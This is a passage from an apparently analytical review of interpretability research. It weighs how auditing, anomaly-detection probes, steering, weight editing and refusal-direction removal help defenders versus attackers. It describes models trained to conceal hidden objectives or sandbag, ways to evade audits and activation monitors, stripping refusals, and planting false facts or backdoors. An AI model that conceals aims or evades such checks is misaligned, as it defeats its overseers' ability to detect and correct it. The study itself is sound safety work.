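All this affects how much comfort anyone should take from a clean audit. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden objective, and let s be the chance that the audit finds it if it exists. If auditors never raise false alarms, the probability that the objective is there after a clean audit is

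p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behavior before an audit. If the audit detects such behaviors 86.6% of the time, as the best tool did on the easiest models in AuditBench, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.5%. If it detects them 22.2% of the time, the average on the hardest models, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. Nobody knows the detection rate for a real model. AuditBench also doesn't measure how often an agent would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none, because every model in it has a planted behavior and an agent can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty.

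### Is auditing for deception out of reach?

In 2023, Segerie put the field at level two of Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels would help against deception. Segerie did not think that working out random circuits one by one was a plausible way to find deception, and expected that if a lab ever discovered a deceptive model, it would do so by ordinary prompting. Segerie preferred to aim for models that reason in plain English, which people could read directly.

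One commenter objected that new science shouldn't have to show a clear path to usefulness, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. Segerie answered that this argument proves too much, which seems right, because a funder could use it to support almost any project. A researcher whom Segerie had quoted on the difficulty of the problem made a stronger objection, agreeing that detecting deception with interpretability is difficult but arguing that the alternatives are harder still. A model can deceive without writing its deception down where people can read it, and penalizing written deception might only teach the model to hide it better. Another commenter thought that reverse engineering a model in detail would have to succeed almost completely to be useful, but that tools that look for larger patterns would not.

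The evidence since then supports parts of both positions. Prompting beat white-box tools in AuditBench, as Segerie would have expected. But auditors can find objectives that a model has been trained to conceal, so auditing for deception is at least partly possible. Black-box methods fell short in the sandbagging game, and Anthropic's interpretability team now says that newer models do more reasoning that never appears in their output, which weakens the case for relying on the reasoning a model writes out. In all these experiments, however, researchers installed both the behavior and the concealment. They did not test a model that had worked out for itself how to get past its auditors, the case that worried Segerie most.

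### What attackers gain from published methods

A proof is just as useful to defenders after it becomes public. If a property holds for every input in a range, an attacker who has read the proof still can't find an exception inside that range and can only look outside it. Verifiers can help attackers in one way, because a counterexample is also an attack. But attackers already have easier ways to search for inputs that fool a network, so verifiers add little to what they can do. This fits the idea that verification has an excellent ratio of benefit to harm, although it does little so far for defenders working with large language models.

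A published feature dictionary gives more help to someone who wants to misuse a model. Ladner and Althoff describe a request about growing a pathogen in which the most active features concern pathogens, so an auditor who reads the features would block it. After a slight rewording, the main features concern workplace culture, and the request would pass. With a public dictionary, an attacker could privately try rewordings until the suspicious features disappeared. Changing one word often altered the top features substantially. In GPT-2's autoencoder, roughly 9 of the top 20 features survived a one-word change at the worst layer, and only about 2 survived when another model rephrased the whole sentence. For Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, the figures were roughly 15 and 10. Some of these changes may accurately reflect differences in how the model processed the new sentence. The attack also requires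 that the reworded request still produce the harmful answer.

A developer racing to build more powerful models would gain most from a complete account of how a model works. Segerie warned that anyone who could rewrite GPT-4 as readable code could also optimize it in many ways, perhaps enough for AI systems to start improving themselves. Today's partial and unstable lists are far from a complete account.

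The adversary with the most to gain from a published audit is probably an insider. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and auditing agent so that other researchers could improve on them, but an insider could use the same materials to practice evading an audit. Their results suggest that this would work to some extent. The training against confession targeted only what the models wrote, yet it also affected white-box tools. Among the models that had learned from documents, these tools produced a gain of almost seven points under the weaker version of the training and a loss of 3.5 under the stronger version. The stronger training protected those models much less against the best black-box tool, which still succeeded 82.6% of the time. An insider who knew exactly which tools the company used could train against them and run the audit privately until the model passed.

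## How well does anomaly detection protect a deployed model?

An auditor who examines a model before release has to search for a hidden behavior without knowing what triggers it. Monitoring the model during use is easier because whenever a backdoor is active, its trigger is in the input, and the monitor only has to detect that something is wrong with that input. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do this without any description of the bad behavior.

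### The same answer for a different reason

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. The model might predict that the diamond will stay visible because it will still be there, or because a thief will replace it with a fake. Someone who sees only the predicted images can't tell which. But suppose the owner has trusted cases in which the diamond appeared on camera because it was in the vault. Researchers could work out how the model reaches its prediction in those cases, which Christiano calls the normal reason. For each new input, they could check whether the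 normal reason still explains the prediction, and flag the input if it doesn't.

Christiano wanted to detect inputs that a model processes in an unusual way, even if the inputs themselves look ordinary. Ordinary outlier detection instead looks for unusual inputs, which the model may process in the usual way. Christiano hoped his approach would help with a model that answers honestly during training only in order to survive, then gives false answers once people rely on it. The false answers might look just as plausible but come from a different mechanism. Developers could then shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged input, although in some situations even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic.

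ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that nobody could find the explanations this plan needs. Most existing detectors use statistics instead. They record a model's activations on trusted inputs, describe the normal range, and flag any activations outside it. This is only a rough substitute, because an activation can be unusual even when the model is answering for the normal reason.

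### Measuring how unusual an activation is

A common statistic for this purpose is the Mahalanobis distance. For an activation h, it is

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

where μ is the average activation on trusted inputs. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries tend to vary together. The distance is large when h differs from the average in a way that trusted activations rarely do.

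Suppose activations have only two entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r between them. The formula then becomes

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the differences from the average on the two entries. Let the average trusted activation be (5, 3) and let r be 0.8, so that when the first entry is high, the second usually is too. Input A has the activation (7, 5), so a and b are both 2, and d² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or about 4.4. Input B has the activation (7, 1), so b is −2, and d² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40. The distances are about 2.1 for A and 6.3 for B.

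A and B are equally far from the average by ordinary distance, and neither has an extreme value on any single entry. But B has a high first entry and a low second one, a combination that trusted activations almost never have. If the trusted activations follow a bell curve, about 11% of them are at least as far out as A, and about two in a billion are at least as far out as B. A threshold of 3 would flag B but not A, and would also flag about 1% of normal inputs. The calculation is the same for real activations, which have thousands of entries.

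A probe needs labeled examples of the behavior it is meant to catch. Suppose a company trains a probe on a known kind of attack and gets w = (1, 1). The probe's score, w·h, is 12 for A and 8 for B. The average trusted activation also scores 8, so the probe rates A as suspicious and B as ordinary. If A is the known attack and B is one that nobody has thought of, the probe catches only A and the anomaly detector catches only B.

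Barez and colleagues say that monitoring a model's internals is difficult partly because it requires choosing which of millions of features to watch. Anomaly detection avoids that decision, but its alarms are less informative. A person who writes in a language missing from the trusted set might look as anomalous as an attacker, and someone has to investigate to tell them apart.

### Tests on models with planted quirks

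In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had trained both models to answer questions correctly when the prompt named one of 16 characters, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named one of 16 others, such as Bob. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The detectors had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

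Johnston and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. No detector worked for every model and task. Detectors generally did well on arithmetic, but on Llama they averaged about 0.5 for questions about city populations and text sentiment, even though the model had learned to answer those questions differently for Bob.

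An easier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. The Mahalanobis detector usually did better on it, probably because it was detecting the name rather than the change in reasoning. A detector in a real deployment could also easily respond to some superficial difference between the trusted inputs and everything else.

Detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, which limited the benefit of using several. EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, also tried detectors that estimate how parts of the model affect its output, but these did not consistently beat detectors that look only at activations. Examining many inputs together helped more. On Mistral, a detector that used all the unlabeled test inputs at once reached 0.936. A company could do the same with a day's traffic, but users would already have the responses by then.

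In the same tests, a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from true statements reached only 0.642 on Mistral, well below the Mahalanobis distance's score. This suggests that a probe may help little when its designers guess wrong about what to look for.

A newer method comes closer to Christiano's idea of comparing reasons. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, they measure how well the model does on trusted examples and how strongly it still favors its original answer to the new input. If both depend on the same mechanism, the two measurements should rise and fall together, so the method flags the new input when they don't.

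Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in Gemma 2 2B. When the trigger was a fixed tag and the model had learned the backdoor well, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 1.000 for the new method. In a harder case, the model turned hostile only when a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance's AUROC fell to 0.554, while the new method's was 0.982. The new method also worked on a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that use activations.

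The new method needs repeated runs of the model and additional calculations, while the Mahalanobis distance needs only one run. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a detector that needs less computation first and theirs to confirm its alarms. Their method also needs trusted inputs on which both the model's answers and its reasoning are normal. A small set is enough for backdoors, but it is unclear where anyone would find such a set if the model had been pursuing a hidden aim throughout training.

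### Probes in production

The internal monitors that Google DeepMind and Anthropic described in January 2026 are probes trained on labeled misuse, not anomaly detectors. They provide better evidence of how activation monitors perform at scale, but little evidence of how well a company could catch something unforeseen.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind used the findings when it deployed probes in Gemini. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over all the tokens missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because a short harmful request hardly changes the average. The probe that the researchers selected for further tests missed 3% of these attacks. It averages its score over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest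 result.

They also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify the prompts:

| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten to avoid detection missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

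The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. It did about as well on simple attacks and much worse on more difficult ones. In the best arrangement, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Flash. This gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty in these comparisons was large.

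*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which also has two stages. The system looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during each conversation, and suspicious exchanges go to a second classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

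Anthropic ran this system on real traffic for a month from December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system marked 0.05% of requests for refusal. Nobody reported how many of those requests were harmless, but the system would have wrongly refused at most one request in 2,000. It used about a fortieth as much compute as running an earlier classifier on every exchange. In about 198,000 attempts to break it, testers found one serious vulnerability, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

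Cunningham and colleagues also tested a probe by itself on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful information. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary chats. This is far lower than the 42.5% that Google DeepMind's probe missed, but the tests are hardly comparable. They covered different subjects, Anthropic's probe could read the response as well as the prompt, and the attackers had not adapted their attempts to this probe.

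The probe and the text classifiers made different mistakes, which may be the most useful result for judging how much probes help defenders. The probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers. So the probe adds to what the company could already do by reading text.

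However, other monitoring methods also take little compute. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude assess each conversation immediately after responding. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. This method doesn't read activations, and it improves as the models do. If it continues to improve, probes may add less for defenders than they do now.

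### When attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a model receives a million prompts a day and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, are attacks. A probe with the error rates that Kramár and colleagues measured on short prompts would catch about 91 of the attacks. It would also flag 0.7% of the other 999,900 prompts, or about 7,000, so only about 1.3% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

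More generally, if p is the share of inputs that are attacks, s is the share of attacks the monitor catches, and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

When p is very small, improving s barely changes this share. Catching all 100 attacks would raise it only to 1.4%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about 12%. This is why Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack when they chose their thresholds.

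A second stage helps for the same reason. Suppose another classifier checks the roughly 7,100 flagged prompts, catches 90% of the attacks among them, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That would leave about 82 real alarms and 70 false ones. These numbers are invented and probably optimistic, because the second classifier is more likely to wrongly flag a harmless prompt if the first one did.

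The ratio of false alarms to real ones is much worse for a rare failure of the model itself. If one input in ten million led a model to act on a hidden aim, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would raise about 70,000 false alarms for each real one, even if it caught every failure. An AUROC of 0.98 doesn't rule this out, because AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, not how many false alarms it raises at a usable threshold.

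False alarms also tend to affect some groups more than others. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five open-weight models on a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests, and their AUROC on similar data was at least 0.996. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs of requests, each pairing a harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. At the same thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones. They had apparently learned to recognize dangerous topics more than harmful requests, so they would have blocked requests from many security researchers and moderators.

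Better training data can reduce this problem. Schwarz's probes, trained on matched pairs, distinguished the two kinds in the three models tested. Google DeepMind's probe was trained partly on harmless security questions and wrongly flagged only 6.7% of new ones. But however much data a probe is trained on, it can't detect whether the person asking has permission to test a computer system if nothing in the conversation shows it.

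Companies must decide how many of these mistakes to accept. Anthropic set Claude Fable 5's classifiers to block a wider range of borderline requests than earlier models' classifiers did, to be more confident of stopping harmful ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to block some work in virology and toxicology.

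### Who gains from a detector

Anomaly detection seems to help defenders much more than attackers. It requires white-box access and a large collection of normal inputs, preferably from the model's own users, and a person who misuses a closed model has neither. The detector's μ and Σ are also of little use except for detection, because they describe normal processing but don't show which change to the model would produce a particular behavior. A probe is somewhat more useful to attackers, because its direction may also work for steering.

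Keenan and colleagues call their method "purely defensive" and see no obvious way for it to speed up harmful capabilities. A developer racing against competitors might still benefit a little. Johnston and colleagues present anomaly detection partly as a way to find and discard faulty training signals, and cleaner training could make a model more capable as well as safer. This gain in capability is probably small compared with the benefit of catching a backdoor.

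So attackers gain almost nothing from this research, apart from what they learn about avoiding detection. The benefit to defenders is harder to judge for anomaly detectors than for probes, which companies already use and which catch attacks that text classifiers miss. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends monitors that read activations as one of several layers of defense, because they are often harder to evade than filters that read only text. Attackers who adapt to these monitors can still sometimes evade them.

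## What have steering and editing given attackers?

Unlike anomaly detectors, steering and editing can help anyone who wants a model to behave differently from how its developer intended. The main result so far has been a large supply of open-weight models that no longer refuse most harmful requests. It is less clear how much interpretability contributed to this, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples).

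### Steering

Steering replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction and α sets how hard to push. Suppose activations have only two entries, and that (1, 2) is both the direction for casual tone, v, and the probe for it, w. A fairly formal sentence has the activation (4, 1), which the probe scores at 6. With α = 3, the activation becomes (7, 7) and the score rises to 21. Steering always adds α(w·v) to the score, whatever the sentence is about, and a negative α pushes toward formal text. A very strong push can break down the text, as it did in the tone experiment, because it takes h outside the range that the later layers learned to work with.

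Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested steering for 50 behaviors on Llama 3.1 8B. They computed each vector from 200 examples, and GPT-4.1 scored the results from 0 to 100. As α increased, the target behavior became stronger, peaked at a low or moderate setting and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. They also tried simply telling the same model how to behave:

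| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering seems able to strengthen a tendency the model already has, but not to supply the facts and vocabulary needed to imitate Marie Curie. Steered answers were also much less coherent than prompted ones, averaging 49 overall compared with about 88, and their relevance scores were little more than half as high.

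Nobody can yet tell in advance which behaviors will respond well to steering. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (r = −0.045) between how well steering worked on a behavior and how much the activations differed between examples and counterexamples of it. They also describe work by Tan and colleagues, who found that many behaviors didn't respond at any layer or strength, and that some moved in the wrong direction.

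These results suggest that steering usually gives attackers little that they couldn't get by prompting. On average, steering beat prompting by only two points at producing misaligned behaviors, and an attacker has to run the model to steer it. There were exceptions, such as making the model invent facts, where steering beat prompting by over 60 points. The tests covered one small model from 2024, so steering may work better or worse on current ones.

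### Editing

Editing makes a small, targeted change to a weight matrix. A matrix W turns an input list k into an output list Wk. Suppose k is the list that represents the Eiffel Tower at some layer, and Wk helps the model to answer "Paris". A researcher who wants the answer to be "Rome" first finds an output t that would produce it, then changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (t − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Multiplying W′ by k now gives exactly t. For any other input q, the output changes by

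(t − Wk) × (k·q) / (k·k)

so an input that has nothing in common with k, in the sense that k·q = 0, is unaffected. If the overlap (k·q)/(k·k) is 0.6, the output moves 60% of the way. That is a problem if q represents a different tower, which should have stayed where it was. It may also be a problem if q is another description of the Eiffel Tower, because 60% might not be enough to change the answer.

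ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, refines this formula to disturb common inputs as little as possible. Their follow-up, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once. Both methods reliably change the answer to the question they target, but the wider effects are harder to control. Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that edited models often missed the implications of a new fact. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still say that the tower overlooks the Seine. When Gupta and colleagues made many edits to the same model in sequence in 2024, it gradually forgot the earlier edits and then abruptly lost much of its general ability.

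### The refusal finding

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each one, they found a single direction that largely controlled whether the model refused. When they removed it, the model answered most harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless requests too. People could also make the removal permanent and share the altered models like any others.

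Removing the direction did little other damage. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics stayed within about 1.5 points of the originals, while scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. This is much better for an attacker than the steering Bas and Novak tested, which roughly halved coherence.

Later work has complicated the idea that refusal has a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests. The different kinds have different directions, but steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing one direction leaves other components of refusal in place, which may partly explain why altered models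 still refuse some requests.

### How many altered models are there?

In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported the figure in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer. The tags include "abliterated", which usually refers to removing the refusal direction, and "uncensored", which can refer to any method of removing safeguards.

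Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model that doesn't refuse requests wasn't necessarily designed for either purpose. In early October, the company took down one model that its creator had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking, but did not explain why it left similar ones up. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn."

The count shows that these models are public, numerous and easy to find, but not how many different models there are, because people often upload compressed copies of someone else's model that can run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026. If the tagged models had the same mix, only about 1,900 of the 6,500 would be originals.

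Tags can also be wrong or missing. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, first searched model descriptions for words suggesting that a model was uncensored, which classified only about 74% of a labeled set correctly. With a better method, they identified 11,598 uncensored models by July 2025. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608. Each count used a different definition. Lin and colleagues, for example, included models that never had any safeguards. The lower figure for July 2026 therefore doesn't mean that the supply has shrunk.

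A tag doesn't show how people use a model. 10a Labs searched public code for signs of use and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended uncensored models. An AI classifier judged 25% of them explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous, but nobody checked its judgments by hand.

### Did the finding cause the growth?

According to Lin and colleagues, the number of new uncensored models began to rise in April 2023, more than a year before Arditi and colleagues published their paper on the refusal direction. Of the models Lin and colleagues had identified by July 2025, 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning and 548 from removing the refusal direction. Most of the others were compressed copies or mixtures of existing models.

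The balance changed when somebody released a free program that automated the removal. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's original models. Producers had released about 89 original models a month over the previous 22 months, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

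This jump came about 17 months after the paper. The finding made the program possible, but the paper alone doesn't seem to have caused a comparable jump. The program doesn't explain all of the increase. It accounted for about 54% of new originals in early 2026, so other methods may still have been producing around 150 a month, well above the earlier average for all methods combined. Part of that difference could be that output was already rising toward the end of the 22 months. Some producers didn't say how they had altered their models, and 10a Labs could find no sign of the technique for 21% of the originals.

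More models did not immediately lead to more applications. Developers were creating about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 by late 2025, but growth sped up in mid-2025, before the program existed. 10a Labs attributes the faster growth to models becoming easier to install. Thirty percent of the applications used a single model family, mainly because people could install it with one command.

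### What did the finding add to fine-tuning?

Arditi and colleagues wrote that their finding "marginally lowers the bar" for attackers compared with fine-tuning. They had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but much of the evidence supports it.

Removing the refusal direction is cheaper than fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues put the cost at under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues had spent less than $200 to remove the safeguards from Llama 2 models of up to that size by fine-tuning. A difference of less than $200 would hardly stop someone planning a serious crime, though it matters to a hobbyist who wants to alter dozens of models. The saving could be much larger for today's biggest open-weight models, because training a model takes far more memory than running it.

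Whether removing the direction takes less skill than fine-tuning depends on the date. Before the automated program appeared, removing the direction required a working knowledge of a model's internals, according to 10a Labs. Fine-tuning required suitable training data, but other people had already published plenty, and off-the-shelf software handled much of the work. So the finding may not have made the job easier for beginners at first, but the program did. Its users have released an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tune on data with the refusals filtered out.

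Neither fine-tuning nor removing the refusal direction is clearly more effective at making models answer harmful requests. Lin and colleagues sent 55 such requests to each of 12 fine-tuned models and 12 models with the refusal direction removed. The fine-tuned models answered 77.6% and the others 68.0%, but the fine-tuned group had also answered more before the change, 20.6% compared with 12.5%. Fine-tuning therefore raised the share by 57 percentage points and removing the direction raised it by 55.5, a negligible difference in such a small sample. The researchers counted any response without a known refusal phrase as an answer, so these figures may include some useless responses.

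Damage to the model is harder to compare, because these studies didn't measure general ability after applying both methods to the same models. Arditi and colleagues reported small losses from removing the direction, which suggests that this method at least preserves most of a model's abilities. Careless fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks, but fine-tuning can also teach it new ones. Some of the models that Lin and colleagues found had extra training in offensive hacking, a skill that removing refusals can't add.

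Attackers also have options that require neither method. GPT-J, an early open model with no safety training, reportedly powered criminal chatbots sold on underground forums. Some newer models have safeguards that are easy to get around. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, between 64% and 100% of the time. They work at Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer. Stokel-Walker reports that in one set of their tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. If the less successful techniques did not change the weights, removing the refusals raised compliance by at most 36 percentage points.

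The finding, then, probably helped skilled attackers only a little. It may have mattered more because it led to a program that many more people could use. Even so, a person with no technical skill who downloads a finished model gained from the finding only if no fine-tuned model of similar quality would otherwise have been available. This seems unlikely for small, popular models, which hobbyists were already fine-tuning in large numbers. It is more plausible for very large or very new models, where a cheap method lets people produce altered versions that might otherwise have come much later or not at all. By November 2026, Hugging Face users were offering altered versions of both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, another strong Chinese model.

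The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from giving everyone access to models with the safeguards already removed.

Nobody can measure the resulting harm directly. People run these models on their own computers, so developers cannot see what they ask, as WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* explains. The evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. Several people on X said they had used such models to make pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. Even if that claim is true, it is unclear whether the model was fine-tuned, had lost its refusal direction, or never had safeguards. Nobody can know how soon another team would have made the same discovery if Arditi and colleagues had not published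 theirs. Developers have also used the finding to build defenses, so its net effect is uncertain.

### Planted facts and backdoors

An attacker could also use editing to plant a false claim in a model, then share the edited model as if it were the original. In 2023, the security company Mithril Security demonstrated this by using ROME to make a copy of GPT-J misname the first person on the moon, then uploading the copy to Hugging Face. The model's other answers remained almost unchanged. Researchers have shown that editing can also install backdoors.

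Fine-tuning and poisoned training data can do both of these things too, and a company that runs a chatbot can make it repeat a false claim by including an instruction in its prompt. Editing is more precise. If it changes only one answer, ordinary tests of the model's abilities are unlikely to reveal the change. This advantage shrinks for more ambitious attacks, because a convincing false story usually involves many connected facts, and edited models often contradict themselves about the consequences of a single edited fact.

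No one has counted maliciously edited models, so there is no figure to compare with the 6,500 on Hugging Face. People who remove a model's refusals usually advertise it because their users want that, but anyone who plants a false fact or a backdoor has good reason to hide it. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

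## Can reading a model be separated from changing it?

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by reading models. They compared activations on harmful requests with activations on harmless ones. Other people then used the direction to change models. One objection to prioritizing methods for reading models is that this will keep happening, because nobody can learn to read a model well without also learning how to change it.

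Lucius Bushnaq made a strong case for this in an opinion in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Bushnaq guessed that to detect deception, researchers would need to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, in ordinary code and without any training. Developers found today's designs largely by guesswork, so Bushnaq saw little sign that they get the most out of their hardware and data. Anyone who could write a model by hand might therefore be able to build far more powerful ones. On this view, reading and changing models belong to a single tech tree, the chart in a strategy game that shows which technologies must be developed before others. The interpretability company Goodfire uses the same image more enthusiastically. It wants to control what models learn during training, and describes this goal and the research behind it as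 "an extremely deep tech tree".

Bushnaq was writing about a level of understanding that nobody has reached. For current tools, the objection depends on three claims: that a probe is already a steering vector, that researchers have to change a model to confirm what they have read, and that auditors need steering to do their job.

### Is a probe already a steering vector?

Steering with a vector v adds α(w·v) to a probe's score, as in the tone example. If v is the probe's own vector, w, the score rises by

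α(w·w) = α‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of w's entries. That sum is positive, so a positive α always raises the score. If w = (2, 1) and h = (3, 1), the score is 7. With α = 2, the activation becomes (7, 3) and the score becomes 17, a rise of 2 × 5 = 10.

Anyone who has a linear probe can change a model's activations so that the probe detects the concept. This takes no further research, and many researchers already do it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, tests several methods that use the same vector to detect a concept and to steer the model.

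But the probe isn't part of the model. The model's output depends on how its later layers respond to h, and they may respond to a different direction. Suppose they respond only to u·h, where u = (1, −2). Then u·h is 3 − 2 = 1 before steering and 7 − 6 = 1 afterwards, so the model behaves exactly as before even though the probe's score has more than doubled. In general, steering along w changes u·h by α(u·w), which is zero whenever u and w are at right angles.

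Training can easily give a probe a direction that is partly irrelevant to the property it detects. Suppose the activation vectors of casual and formal sentences differ only in the first entry, by 1 on average. The second entry reflects the topic, which also affects the first, so the two entries have a correlation of 0.8. If both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the best linear probe is proportional to (5, −4). Subtracting the second entry cancels much of the variation due to topic. This probe separates casual from formal sentences by 1.67 standard deviations, compared with 1 for a probe that uses only the first entry. As a steering vector, however, it lowers the topic entry by 4 for every 5 it adds to the tone entry. The difference between the two averages, (1, 0), detects tone less well, but steering with it changes only the tone entry.

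This may be why Bajwa and Poesio got better detectors of deception from trained classifiers and better steering vectors from differences of averages, although it doesn't explain why sycophancy showed the reverse. Sparse autoencoders have separate weights for the two jobs. The encoder calculates how active each feature is, and the decoder holds the directions that rebuild the activation. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) treat the decoder's directions as the features because the encoder's weights may reflect more than the concept itself.

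Later layers can also respond differently to the same direction depending on its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found one vector that steered a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A probe along that vector would show only a score that rose steadily with the strength. Hewitt searched for a vector with this property, so most directions may not have it, but the result shows that a higher score isn't enough to predict what the model will do.

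In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (*Ghost Hunt*) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used a direction built from questions that Anthropic had used in a probe for backdoored models, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

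The mathematical claim is correct, but it is less useful to attackers than it seems. Anyone with white-box access to the model can easily try a published probe as a steering vector, but the steering may not work.

### Do researchers have to change a model to understand it?

Probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, as Sharkey and colleagues note, so researchers usually change a feature to test whether the model uses it.

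Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results, gives an example. Researchers asked a model for the color of grass and found two features that seemed to represent green. Both were active on the same token and had similar labels. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern green as a numerical color code. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

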